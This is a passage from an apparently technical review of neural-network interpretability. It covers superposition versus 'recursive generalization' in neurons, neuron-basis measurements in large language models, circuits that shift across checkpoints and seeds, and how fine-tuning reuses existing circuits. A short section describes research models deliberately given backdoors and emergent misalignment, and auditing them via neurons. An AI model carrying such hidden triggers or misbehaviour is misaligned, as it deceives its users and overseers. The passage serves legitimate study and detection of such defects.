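A neuron can also be polysemantic when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes features that are orthogonal to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. For instance, two neurons can represent two features along the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are only as many features as neurons. Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore not evidence of superposition.

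### Recursive generalization

Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the startup Goodfire, had long accepted the superposition account. His main example of recursive generalization is a language-model neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated features that happened to share a neuron.

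This kind of growth would fit how gradient descent works. A ReLU neuron learns only from examples that activate it, so it can most easily extend its response to inputs that already activate it slightly. However, an unrelated input can also activate the neuron weakly by chance, so this argument doesn't rule out the neuron coming to respond to unrelated things.

Cammarata's evidence comes partly from InceptionV1, where researchers originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He retrained the network with the same size and training data, but added later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He then judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer to be easily interpretable. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly understandable. In the smaller versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car,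 while in the larger ones different neurons responded to specific kinds.

He concludes that a network with too little room learns coarser concepts instead of combining unrelated ones. The result fits his account, but it isn't strong evidence against superposition, because the toy model also merges features into coarser ones if they tend to occur together. The last-layer result is a bigger problem for superposition. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixtures, a better architecture alone should not have removed them, unless it also reduced the number of features the layer had to represent.

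Cammarata also reinterprets the original examples. *Zoom In* described a car feature that appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, presumably so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind. He argues that the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. But almost any two objects have some shape in common, so a resemblance found afterwards is weak evidence. His observations of neurons during training are more relevant. When he retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find, they came to respond to additional things that he considers reasonably close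 to what they already detected.

For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The audit treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate *poles*. About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata says the exact numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

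Because the audit counts each neuron's poles separately, it can also miss one kind of sharing. In the two-feature toy model, the hidden number is positive for one feature and negative for the other. A neuron that worked this way would be in superposition, but the audit would record two poles with one job each. Researchers would have to compare the two poles of each neuron to find it. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

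### Measurements in large language models

In November 2026, Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire published a more technical study. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model like OLMoE. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on every forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%.

They also traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped the neuron's strong activations by circuit. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. For example, one neuron that responded to Colorado had a rare second group for tornadoes.

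Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested these descriptions in three ways:

- From the description alone, a language model predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description recovered 73% of the damage that ablating the neuron had done, as a share of the damage that could be restored.
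- The agents could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, since telling text about Colorado from random text doesn't require a precise description. The simulation is harder, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation test on 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed on each token to stay within a 2.9% rise in loss fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The Goodfire result also left out an additional MLP, the *shared expert*, that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included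 it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from how a mixture-of-experts model sorts tokens among its experts. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective when measured on the tokens sent to their expert, and almost as selective when measured on tokens grouped by an ordinary clustering algorithm. They did not run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

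*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that small sets of neurons can explain a behaviour. About 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement, and circuits made of MLP neurons were as sparse as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. However, sparse activity doesn't favour either account of polysemanticity. Superposition works only when features are rare, so it too predicts neurons that are mostly inactive.

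A better test is what a neuron contributes when it fires. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded both to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and in both cases the neuron raised the probability of "John".

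This neuron looks polysemantic only if we ignore its output. It may have learned to respond to both questions because they have the same next word, so it doesn't fit either account very closely. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. If it were used for two unrelated features, we might expect this vector to contain parts of both, with other neurons cancelling the part that doesn't belong. The 1% figure is therefore evidence against widespread sharing. But it covers concepts added at the same time, so a neuron could still add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative.

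### Evidence that features compete for space

The clearest evidence of crowding in a trained language model concerns connections between features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters for *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. In this model, the current token directly affects the score of every possible next token through the residual stream. Each of these effects is a *virtual weight*, the product of one token's embedding and another token's output vector. A vocabulary of 4,096 tokens gives almost 17 million virtual weights, but they all depend on about two million of the model's parameters, so training can't set each one independently.

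As a result, some virtual weights are large but useless. The largest one from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues call such harmful or irrelevant connections *interference weights*. These weights persist because other paths usually outweigh their effects.

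To study the MLP as well, the researchers replaced it with a *transcoder*, a learned dictionary that approximates the MLP's output. This gave them about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% with the smallest estimated effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But nearly half of the weights they sampled were helpful on average. The model therefore seems to contain more useful connections than it has parameters, as one would expect if circuits share space.

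However, the path from "IN" to "utions" doesn't go through any neurons, so it shows crowding only in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a model can have crowding in its residual stream without having it in its neurons. The residual stream needs more compression because every layer communicates through it. The one-billion-parameter Pythia model, for example, has 131,072 neurons but a residual stream of only 2,048 dimensions. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. If she is right, the interference weights and the Goodfire results don't conflict, and the remaining dispute is only about neurons.

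Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested crowding in neurons more directly. They trained small networks on logical formulas with several *clauses*, each consisting of four true-or-false inputs. The correct answer is "true" if all four inputs in at least one clause are true. They then split every neuron into two, gave each half some of the original input weights, and removed enough weights to keep the total number the same. With eight clauses and eight original neurons, the results after further training were:

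| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not split | 78.7% |
| Split at random | 88.7% |
| Split so that each clause's inputs stay together | 99.4% |

A rough calculation shows why even a random split helps. Two clauses interfere in a neuron only if that neuron receives all eight of their inputs. If each input goes to one of the two halves at random, all eight have a 1 in 128 chance of going to the same half. In line with the superposition account, the gains were generally larger with more clauses per neuron, though they levelled off beyond about 16 clauses. Splitting neurons also improved several image classifiers.

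These experiments show that interference between features in shared neurons can reduce accuracy, but it is less clear from them why the features came to share neurons. The original network had as many neurons as clauses, and one neuron can detect one clause, so the network could have given each clause its own neuron, but training didn't find that solution. This is closer to the learning failure that Cammarata describes in the original InceptionV1 than to an efficient use of scarce neurons. The clauses have no inputs in common and are unrelated by design, so recursive generalization doesn't explain the mixing either.

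Several researchers criticised Cammarata's essay soon after it appeared, according to the same summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of the field. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

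Potts's criticism applies less to the November studies, which contain measurements. Hilton's criticism still applies, because a description of every neuron would not explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons work together on one token. The November studies also tested neurons in finished models, so they can't show how those neurons came to respond to several things.

### Observations during training that would separate the accounts

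The most direct test would be to follow individual neurons through closely spaced checkpoints and record when each new response appears. If neurons grow by recursive generalization, a new response should first appear on inputs that resemble those the neuron already detects. The "diy" neuron might first respond to "do it yourself" in texts that also contain "diy". If features share neurons through superposition, an unrelated response could appear without this intermediate stage. The standard Pythia checkpoints may be too far apart for this test after the first thousand training steps, because a neuron could generalize several times between two of them.

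Researchers would also need a standard for what counts as related. They could show people pairs of things that the same neuron responds to, mixed with pairs taken from different neurons, without saying which is which. If people don't judge the same-neuron pairs to be more closely related than the others, observers are probably imagining the connections.

Changing the training data would be a stronger test. Researchers could remove every text that links "diy" with "do it yourself" but keep other texts that contain either one. If the neuron came to respond to both because the removed texts linked them, a model trained without those texts should be less likely to have such a neuron. If superposition is the cause, the removal should, if anything, make such a neuron more likely, because features that don't occur together interfere less.

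Training with several seeds would also help distinguish the two explanations. Recursive generalization predicts that related responses will keep sharing a neuron across seeds, while superposition allows many different groupings. But the toy model also favours some groupings over others, so researchers would have to check how often the features in each recurring group occur together. This would support recursive generalization if they tend to occur together, and superposition if they almost never do.

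Finally, one could add neurons to a network partway through training, as Kong and colleagues did, and watch how its existing neurons change. If a neuron responded to unrelated features because the network had too few neurons, those features should move to separate neurons and the loss should fall. If the neuron represented one broad concept, it should split into neurons for narrower versions of that concept, like the car neurons in Cammarata's larger networks.

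## Whether circuits stay the same later in training and in other runs

Neurons and attention heads can change roles long after a model has learned a task, and different components can fill the same role in runs with different seeds. The value of a published circuit therefore depends partly on how well it describes later checkpoints and other runs.

### An agreement circuit that shrinks and moves

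Yao and colleagues provide the most detailed record of one circuit over time. They followed subject-verb agreement in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model and in ten seeds of the 410-million-parameter one. They counted a pair of sentences, one singular and one plural, as correct only if the model gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one in both. At step 512, every model got less than 2% of the pairs right, because all of them gave the singular verb a higher probability whatever the subject was. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, the median accuracy of the ten seeds was 97%, and the larger model reached 99%. Accuracy then fell slightly, ending at a median of 92% for the ten seeds and 95% for the larger model.

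The circuit changed much more than the accuracy did. The table shows results for the larger model. "Neurons" is the number of neurons needed at the subject's position to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. For each head, the table gives the lower of its two scores. Head 15.7 is head 7 in layer 15, counting from zero.

| Step | Neurons | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
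| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

Most of the shrinking was over by step 18,000, and after that the important neurons stayed largely the same. Of the 21 neurons at step 18,000, 18 were still among the 31 at the end. However, the head that carried their signal to the verb changed. To trace this, Yao and colleagues patched a neuron, then repeated the patch while holding one head's input from that position fixed. Any effect that disappeared must have gone through that head. Early in training, most of the top neurons worked through head 15.7. Later they worked through both 15.7 and 13.7, and at the end mostly through 13.7. This gradual shift is possible because every later head can read a neuron's output from the residual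 stream.

For the final checkpoint, Yao and colleagues built a smaller circuit by hand from 18 neurons and head 13.7. Ten of the neurons respond to plural nouns at the subject's position. The head carries this information to the position before the verb, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the score of the correct verb form. The total of 18 is not comparable with the counts in the table, which come from an automatic ranking and cover only the subject's position. The circuit's necessity was 78% and its sufficiency 83%, and it did nearly as well on 80 sentences from Wikipedia. But it leaves out the first layer's MLP, which may be where the model first represents the subject's number, and it failed when an adverb came just before the verb. Choosing the 18 neurons also took several judgement calls, and the researchers built a circuit by hand only for the larger model.

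The other seeds suggest that the shrinking is general. In the eight that trained normally, the number of neurons fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end. The movement between heads was less regular. The leading head changed in six of the ten seeds. The new one was in an earlier layer in three seeds, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one.

The remaining two seeds are the ones with sudden spikes in the loss, and their agreement circuits grew again at exactly those points. One later returned to a small circuit of 30 neurons, none of them among the 12 it had used at step 50,000, and its accuracy on agreement had hardly dropped. A model can apparently rebuild the same skill from different neurons, at least after this kind of disruption.

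It is not clear why the circuit shrinks. Yao and colleagues compare it to the replacement of memorised answers in grokking, and suggest that the early, diffuse circuit serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one. But in grokking, removing the memorised answers makes the network better on unseen examples, whereas here accuracy fell slightly. Weight decay might favour a circuit with fewer parts, but Yao and colleagues didn't test this by training models without it.

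### Attention sinks and departing induction heads

Induction circuits also change after they form. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Yongzhong Xu tracked them across up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Xu also tracked *attention sinks*, heads that put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. A common explanation for sinks is that a head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere.

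In OLMo 1B, several induction heads were present by 23 billion tokens of training, but sinks did not make up half of all heads until 264 billion, about 11 times as many. In OLMoE, the corresponding figures were 20 billion and 419 billion, a factor of 21. OLMoE's gap may be larger, since its earliest public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens and its induction heads may have formed before then. In Pythia 1B, both kinds of head had begun to appear by 6 billion tokens, but sinks did not make up half of the heads until the end of training, at 300 billion. Heads that became sinks remained sinks for the rest of training.

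Induction heads were less permanent. Xu compared the heads that passed an induction test when the circuit first formed with those that passed it at the end, and divided the number in both groups by the number in either. This overlap was about a third in all three models. (Two groups of four heads that share two have an overlap of one third, so the change is smaller than it may sound.) In OLMo 1B, the circuit only gained heads, but the other two models also lost strong ones. OLMoE's two best early induction heads initially attended to the right position 165 and 156 times as strongly as to a typical other position, but by the end these ratios had fallen to 3 and 1.

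A head can lose the induction pattern and still help with the task. To check, Xu removed heads and measured how often the model could complete a repeated pair of tokens in otherwise random text:

| Heads removed from the final model | What they had become | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, three former induction heads | Attention sinks | +0.3 points |
| OLMoE, one former induction head | Attention sink | −0.3 points |
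| OLMoE, one former induction head | Duplicate-token head | −3.1 points |
| OLMoE, a head that never did induction | Duplicate-token head | −3.2 points |

Removing Pythia's three heads had lowered accuracy by 10.2 points when the circuit first formed, so they were part of it then and later left. A duplicate-token head attends from the current token to an earlier occurrence of the same token. In the alternative construction that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2, an earlier head supplies the position of that occurrence, and the induction head attends to the token after it. The OLMoE head in the third row therefore seems to have changed roles within the induction circuit, and a search for only the final copying pattern would miss it.

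Accuracy on this test was only about 4 to 5% with all heads in place, so a three-point drop is most of the model's ability on it, but the measurements are also noisy. Xu also removed random heads from the same layers, and the effects were much smaller. Still, only OLMoE had former induction heads that became duplicate-token heads, and each model had only one training run.

### One algorithm carried out by different heads

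If the heads change, the model may or may not be using a new algorithm. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested this on a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". In the Pythia models, the circuit works in three steps:

1. Induction heads, and in most models duplicate-token heads, detect that "John" has occurred before.
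2. A second group of heads uses this to steer the next group away from "John".
3. *Name-mover heads* attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while *copy-suppression heads* lower the score of the repeated name.

In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, while other heads took over. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads that had each role and measured how much of the effect at each step of the algorithm went through them. If the model had switched to another algorithm, these shares should have fallen. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they stayed roughly constant, mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the algorithm's last step.

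This is compatible with the turnover in the agreement circuit. Whichever head mattered most, the model still carried the subject's number to the verb through a late attention head. But almost any transformer that solves agreement has to do something like that, so the stability is more informative for indirect object identification, where the description of the algorithm is more specific. Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability only on that task, and they caution that results may differ on harder tasks with more possible solutions.

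Redundancy probably explains how heads can change without harming the model. In the character-matching network that Singh and colleagues studied, several induction heads performed the same function and their contributions added up. Training can weaken one such head and strengthen another with almost no increase in loss.

### In-context learning that fades

In some experiments, on tasks that a network can solve in two ways, the network does replace one algorithm with the other. Typically, the network reads pairs of images and labels and then labels another image. It can find the matching image in the context and copy its label, as an induction circuit does, or it can store each image's usual label in its weights. Researchers tell the two apart by testing the network on contexts with new labels, where only copying works.

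*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that accuracy on this test of in-context learning rose and then slowly fell, while the training loss kept decreasing. Accuracy fell even when the context always contained the answer, which the network could have kept copying. Earlier researchers had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so the ability looked permanent.

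The network may still use the context later in training. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), a hybrid strategy took over that combined the labels in the context with what the network had stored about the image. The earlier strategy and the hybrid were both present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences. When the context paired images with the wrong labels, the network followed the context earlier in training and the pairings it had learned later on.

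*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models this with a gate that chooses between a predictor that uses the context and one that uses the weights. Such a gate should move away from the context once the stored answers are more accurate, which requires material that the network can memorise. In the main experiments of *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), each of about 410 million training contexts defined its own classes, far too many to store. The paper reproduces the fading in a separate setting where the network could memorise.

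A network can also rely on its weights first and come to prefer the context later. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) reports this shift on a task where the network had to approximate a function that was only moderately stable. On an image-labeling task where the correct labels never changed during training, it reports that reliance on the context faded instead.

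Some evidence also comes from natural text. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) examined how BERT-style models work out whether a word is a noun or an adjective. Their ability to infer this from the sentence when the word was unfamiliar dropped to chance after fairly few training steps, while a less demanding form of in-context learning declined much more slowly. Such a loss could easily go unnoticed on a benchmark of familiar words, because the model can answer from memory. However, in the models that Olsson and colleagues followed, the in-context learning score stayed constant after its early jump, and varied text contains too many new combinations to memorise. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that large language models generally lose in-context learning.

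### What different seeds have in common

The clearest evidence on whether separate training runs produce the same circuit comes from networks that learn group arithmetic, because researchers can describe all the solutions these networks use. A *group* is a set of operations that can be carried out in sequence, such as adding hours on a clock or rearranging a row of objects. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to combine two elements of a group. The networks represented each element as a matrix and combined elements by multiplying their matrices, which generalises the sines and cosines used for modular addition. Most groups allow several sets of matrices, called *representations*, and the networks differed in which ones they learned and in what order. The results therefore support *weak* universality, meaning that networks draw on the same family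 of solutions, but not *strong* universality, which would require them to learn the same solutions from that family.

Researchers cannot list the family of solutions for a language model, so they compare the outputs or components of different runs. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often Pythia models with different seeds gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because all the models began with the same wrong answers. By step 10,000 it had dropped to about 0.5, where it stayed. Two models with nearly equal accuracy can therefore differ on many individual questions.

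Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probabilities that Pythia models gave to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions:

$$D(p, q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

Here $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the probabilities that two models with different seeds give to token $s$. Averaged over pairs of models and many contexts, the divergence went through four phases:

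| Steps | Difference between seeds | What the models were learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Almost constant | Very little, all tokens about equally likely |
| 16–256 | Falls sharply | Overall word frequencies |
| 256–2,000 | Rises sharply | To use the context |
| From 2,000 | Slowly falls in larger models | In-context learning improves as induction heads form |

During the third phase, every model got better at predicting text, but the models' predictions became less alike. The smallest models never became similar again. The largest had only 410 million parameters, so the trend may continue in larger ones. Predictions from different seeds were most similar on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, they ended up further apart than they had been at the random start. These results cover only outputs, and two models could make the same predictions with different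 circuits.

Single neurons match less well across runs. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, recorded neuron activity over 100 million tokens in GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. Only 1 to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs, and most of these had a clear interpretation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through the training of five new models. They appeared early and became more common, over 80% of them still had counterparts at later checkpoints, and removing them significantly raised the loss. The models may share more than 1 to 5% of their features, because this method misses a feature that one model represents in a single neuron and another spreads over several.

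Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, made a similar comparison for attention heads. They trained 50 copies of each small architecture (two to eight layers) and five of each GPT-2-sized one. For each head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run, and averaged the similarity over runs. In an eight-layer model, the average was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. Middle layers were generally the least stable, especially in deeper models. The residual stream differed less between runs than the heads did, which suggests different heads can supply similar information.

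Heads matched better across runs when the optimiser used weight decay. One guess is that weight decay leaves fewer equally good ways to divide the work among heads. However, a high matching score doesn't show that two heads do the same useful work, because two attention sinks have nearly identical attention patterns whatever else they contribute.

### Forked runs and linear mode connectivity

When two finished runs differ, researchers can *fork* a run to find out when the difference became permanent. They copy its weights at some step and continue training the copies on data in different orders. If forks from step 500 end up with different circuits but forks from step 2,000 always end up with the same one, the outcome was settled between those steps. In the agreement example, researchers could fork the larger Pythia model at step 2,000. If every copy later switched to head 13.7, the switch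 would already have been determined at that step, when the head still scored under 4%.

*Linear mode connectivity* is a way to compare the copies without knowing anything about their circuits. Researchers average the two sets of weights in different proportions and measure the loss along the line between them. The *barrier* is

$$\max_{0 \le t \le 1} L\big((1-t)\,w_A + t\,w_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(w_A) + L(w_B)\big)$$

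where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the final weights of the two copies. If the barrier is close to zero, the copies have ended up in the same valley of the loss.

For example, if the two weights in the chain from the deep linear network have to multiply to 1, both could be 1 or both could be −1. Halfway between these solutions both weights are zero, so the output is zero and the loss is 1/2. If the run is forked while the weights are still tiny, the copies may go to opposite solutions, with a barrier between them. Once both weights have grown to 0.3, a different data order is very unlikely to change their signs, so the copies will end up together. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues, who introduced this test in 2020, found that standard image classifiers reached the point where copies end up together early in training.

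A barrier doesn't prove that two models use different algorithms, since both solutions in the example compute exactly the same function. Two models can also use different components without a barrier between them. Suppose two heads' outputs add up to the required signal, and each head has a single adjustable strength. In one model the first head supplies the whole signal, and in the other the second head does. Interpolating between the two models' weights keeps the total the same, so the loss never rises. A shift of work between redundant heads might therefore leave no barrier, and researchers would have to ablate the heads to detect it.

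The test is also hard to apply to runs with different initial weights. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so averaging two unrelated networks mixes neurons with different roles unless researchers match them first. Forked copies avoid most of this problem. The text classifiers that Saphra and her co-authors sorted into clusters were in effect forks, because they all started from the same pretrained model. There were barriers only between models in different clusters. These clusters also generalised differently, so pretraining had not yet settled how the models would generalise.

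### Turnover that comes from the method

An unreliable method for finding circuits can make a stable circuit look unstable. Suppose a circuit consists of the same 20 neurons at two checkpoints, and a method finds all of them both times but also adds 20 random neurons, different each time. The two results then share 20 of the 60 neurons found in total, an overlap of one third, even though the circuit has not changed.

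Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested two common methods, EAP-IG and RelP, on six tasks and five models with two to four billion parameters. Both methods use gradients to estimate how much each component matters, which is much faster than patching the components one by one. For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of components as that example's circuit. They then measured two properties:

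- **Consistency** is the share of an example's circuit that consists of components found in at least half of the task's examples.
- **Specificity** is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is.

| Components | Method | Consistency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 89% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78% | 5.4 points |
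| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 4% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and whole MLPs were consistent, but largely because the same MLPs appeared in every task. Circuits of neurons were specific to their tasks but varied greatly from example to example. Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features in one model, and these features behaved much like neurons.

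The two methods also found different circuits for the same task, with an overlap of only 0.23 for heads and MLPs and 0.16 for neurons. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG and Yao and colleagues used RelP, so differences between their circuits may reflect the methods more than the models.

This doesn't account for the main results on turnover. Yao and colleagues measured how the heads changed by patching and ablating them directly, and a rise from under 4% to 67% is far too large to be noise. Their neuron sets also overlapped heavily between checkpoints, which random errors would not produce. The shrinking is a little less certain, because a method that ranks neurons less accurately early in training would need more of them to reach 50%. Yao and colleagues got similar results with a second version of the ranking,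 but it relies on much the same approximations. Xu measured attention patterns directly, so the turnover in that study doesn't depend on either method, though the overlap ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 depending on the threshold for counting a head. The results most open to doubt are comparisons of whole circuits over time, which Tigges and colleagues made in addition to their tests of individual heads.

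As a control, researchers could find the circuit twice at the same checkpoint, using different examples each time. They would then count as turnover only the change between checkpoints that exceeds the difference between these two results. They would have to repeat the control throughout training, because the method's reliability can change. In the OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters, Li and Subramani found that consistency across examples was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined over the rest of pretraining.

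## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to existing circuits

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further. In *fine-tuning*, they continue gradient descent on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as example conversations. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Either method can change the model's behaviour a great deal, and the new behaviour may come from new circuits or from existing ones used differently.

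In theory, fine-tuning should reuse existing parts, because a circuit forms much sooner when only one of its parts still has to grow, as in the earlier calculation with a three-part circuit. A pretrained model already has many strong parts, so the quickest way to lower a new loss is usually to adjust one of them or connect two. A short fine-tuning run may end before anything else has time to form. This argument is weaker for long runs and for tasks where the old parts are of little use.

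### Old features and new connections

In an influential 2024 study, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues found a case in which fine-tuning reused an existing circuit. They studied entity tracking, in which a model reads something like "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q" and then has to say what box Q contains. Versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic did this better than the original model. In the original, a circuit of attention heads performs the task by tracking the right object's position in the text. Mostly the same circuit performs it in the fine-tuned models, and there the circuit alone did better than the whole original model. The researchers then copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the original and concluded that the gain came mainly from better use of the positional information.

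This is good causal evidence, but the original model could already track entities fairly well, which made it a favourable case for reuse. In 2025, Jake Ward and colleagues found a less simple case in a model trained to reason at length. Such models often backtrack, meaning they stop and reconsider an earlier step. The researchers found a direction in the base model's activations that made the reasoning model backtrack when they added it to the residual stream, but adding it to the base model did not have this effect. The base model therefore already had a relevant feature, and fine-tuning connected it to a new behaviour, so at least part of the circuit is new.

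Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. They used open-weight models that researchers had deliberately given unwanted behaviours of three kinds:

- **Backdoors**, where the model behaves differently when its input contains a certain trigger.
- **Emergent misalignment**, where training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes the model behave badly much more widely.
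- **Subliminal learning**, where a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem unrelated to it.

They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. Neurons are easier to compare here than between runs with different seeds because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. Neuron 500 in layer 10, for example, is the same unit in both models.

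Fine-tuning can change what makes a neuron fire, what it adds to the residual stream, or both. If the neuron only fires more strongly on the same inputs, fine-tuning has strengthened an existing function. If it fires on new inputs but adds the same vector, the model has attached an old output to a new trigger, which would be enough for a simple backdoor. In both cases, someone who knows what the neuron did in the base model can still make a reasonable guess about its effect. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, as one would expect if the neurons' functions had mostly survived. However, a base model can usually produce insecure code or harmful advice already, so training it to do so more often doesn't require much new circuitry.

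Reuse can also create conflicts. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared neuron activity in models with and without safety training, and identified about 5% of neurons as important for safety. Patching the activity of these neurons alone could restore safe behaviour. Many of them were also key neurons for helpfulness, while the key neurons for reasoning and other abilities were different. When the researchers gave the shared neurons the activity they have in a model trained to be helpful, the model became less safe. Giving them the activity they have in a safety-trained model made the model less helpful.

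*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* proposes that the *alignment tax*, the loss of one desirable quality when developers train for another, occurs because the two kinds of training require different activity from the same neurons. The method does not seem to just find neurons that change under any training, because the neurons for reasoning should then have overlapped with the others too.

### Turning a left-to-right model into a diffusion model

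The evidence for reorganisation is better when the new training changes the form of the task. Ordinary language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they write from left to right. A *masked diffusion* model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, using the text on both sides. Training such a model from scratch is expensive, so developers often convert an autoregressive one. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, with their converted versions, Dream-Base-7B and DiffuLLaMA-7B.

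The study used four tasks. Two can be solved from the earlier text alone: indirect object identification (the "John and Mary" task) and greater-than, where the model has to give a year later than one in the prompt. The other two depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers into a calculation that reaches a target, so each step has to fit the final result. In semantic infilling, it supplies a missing phrase between two blocks of text.

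To check this division, they measured how much the later text reduces a diffusion model's uncertainty about a token:

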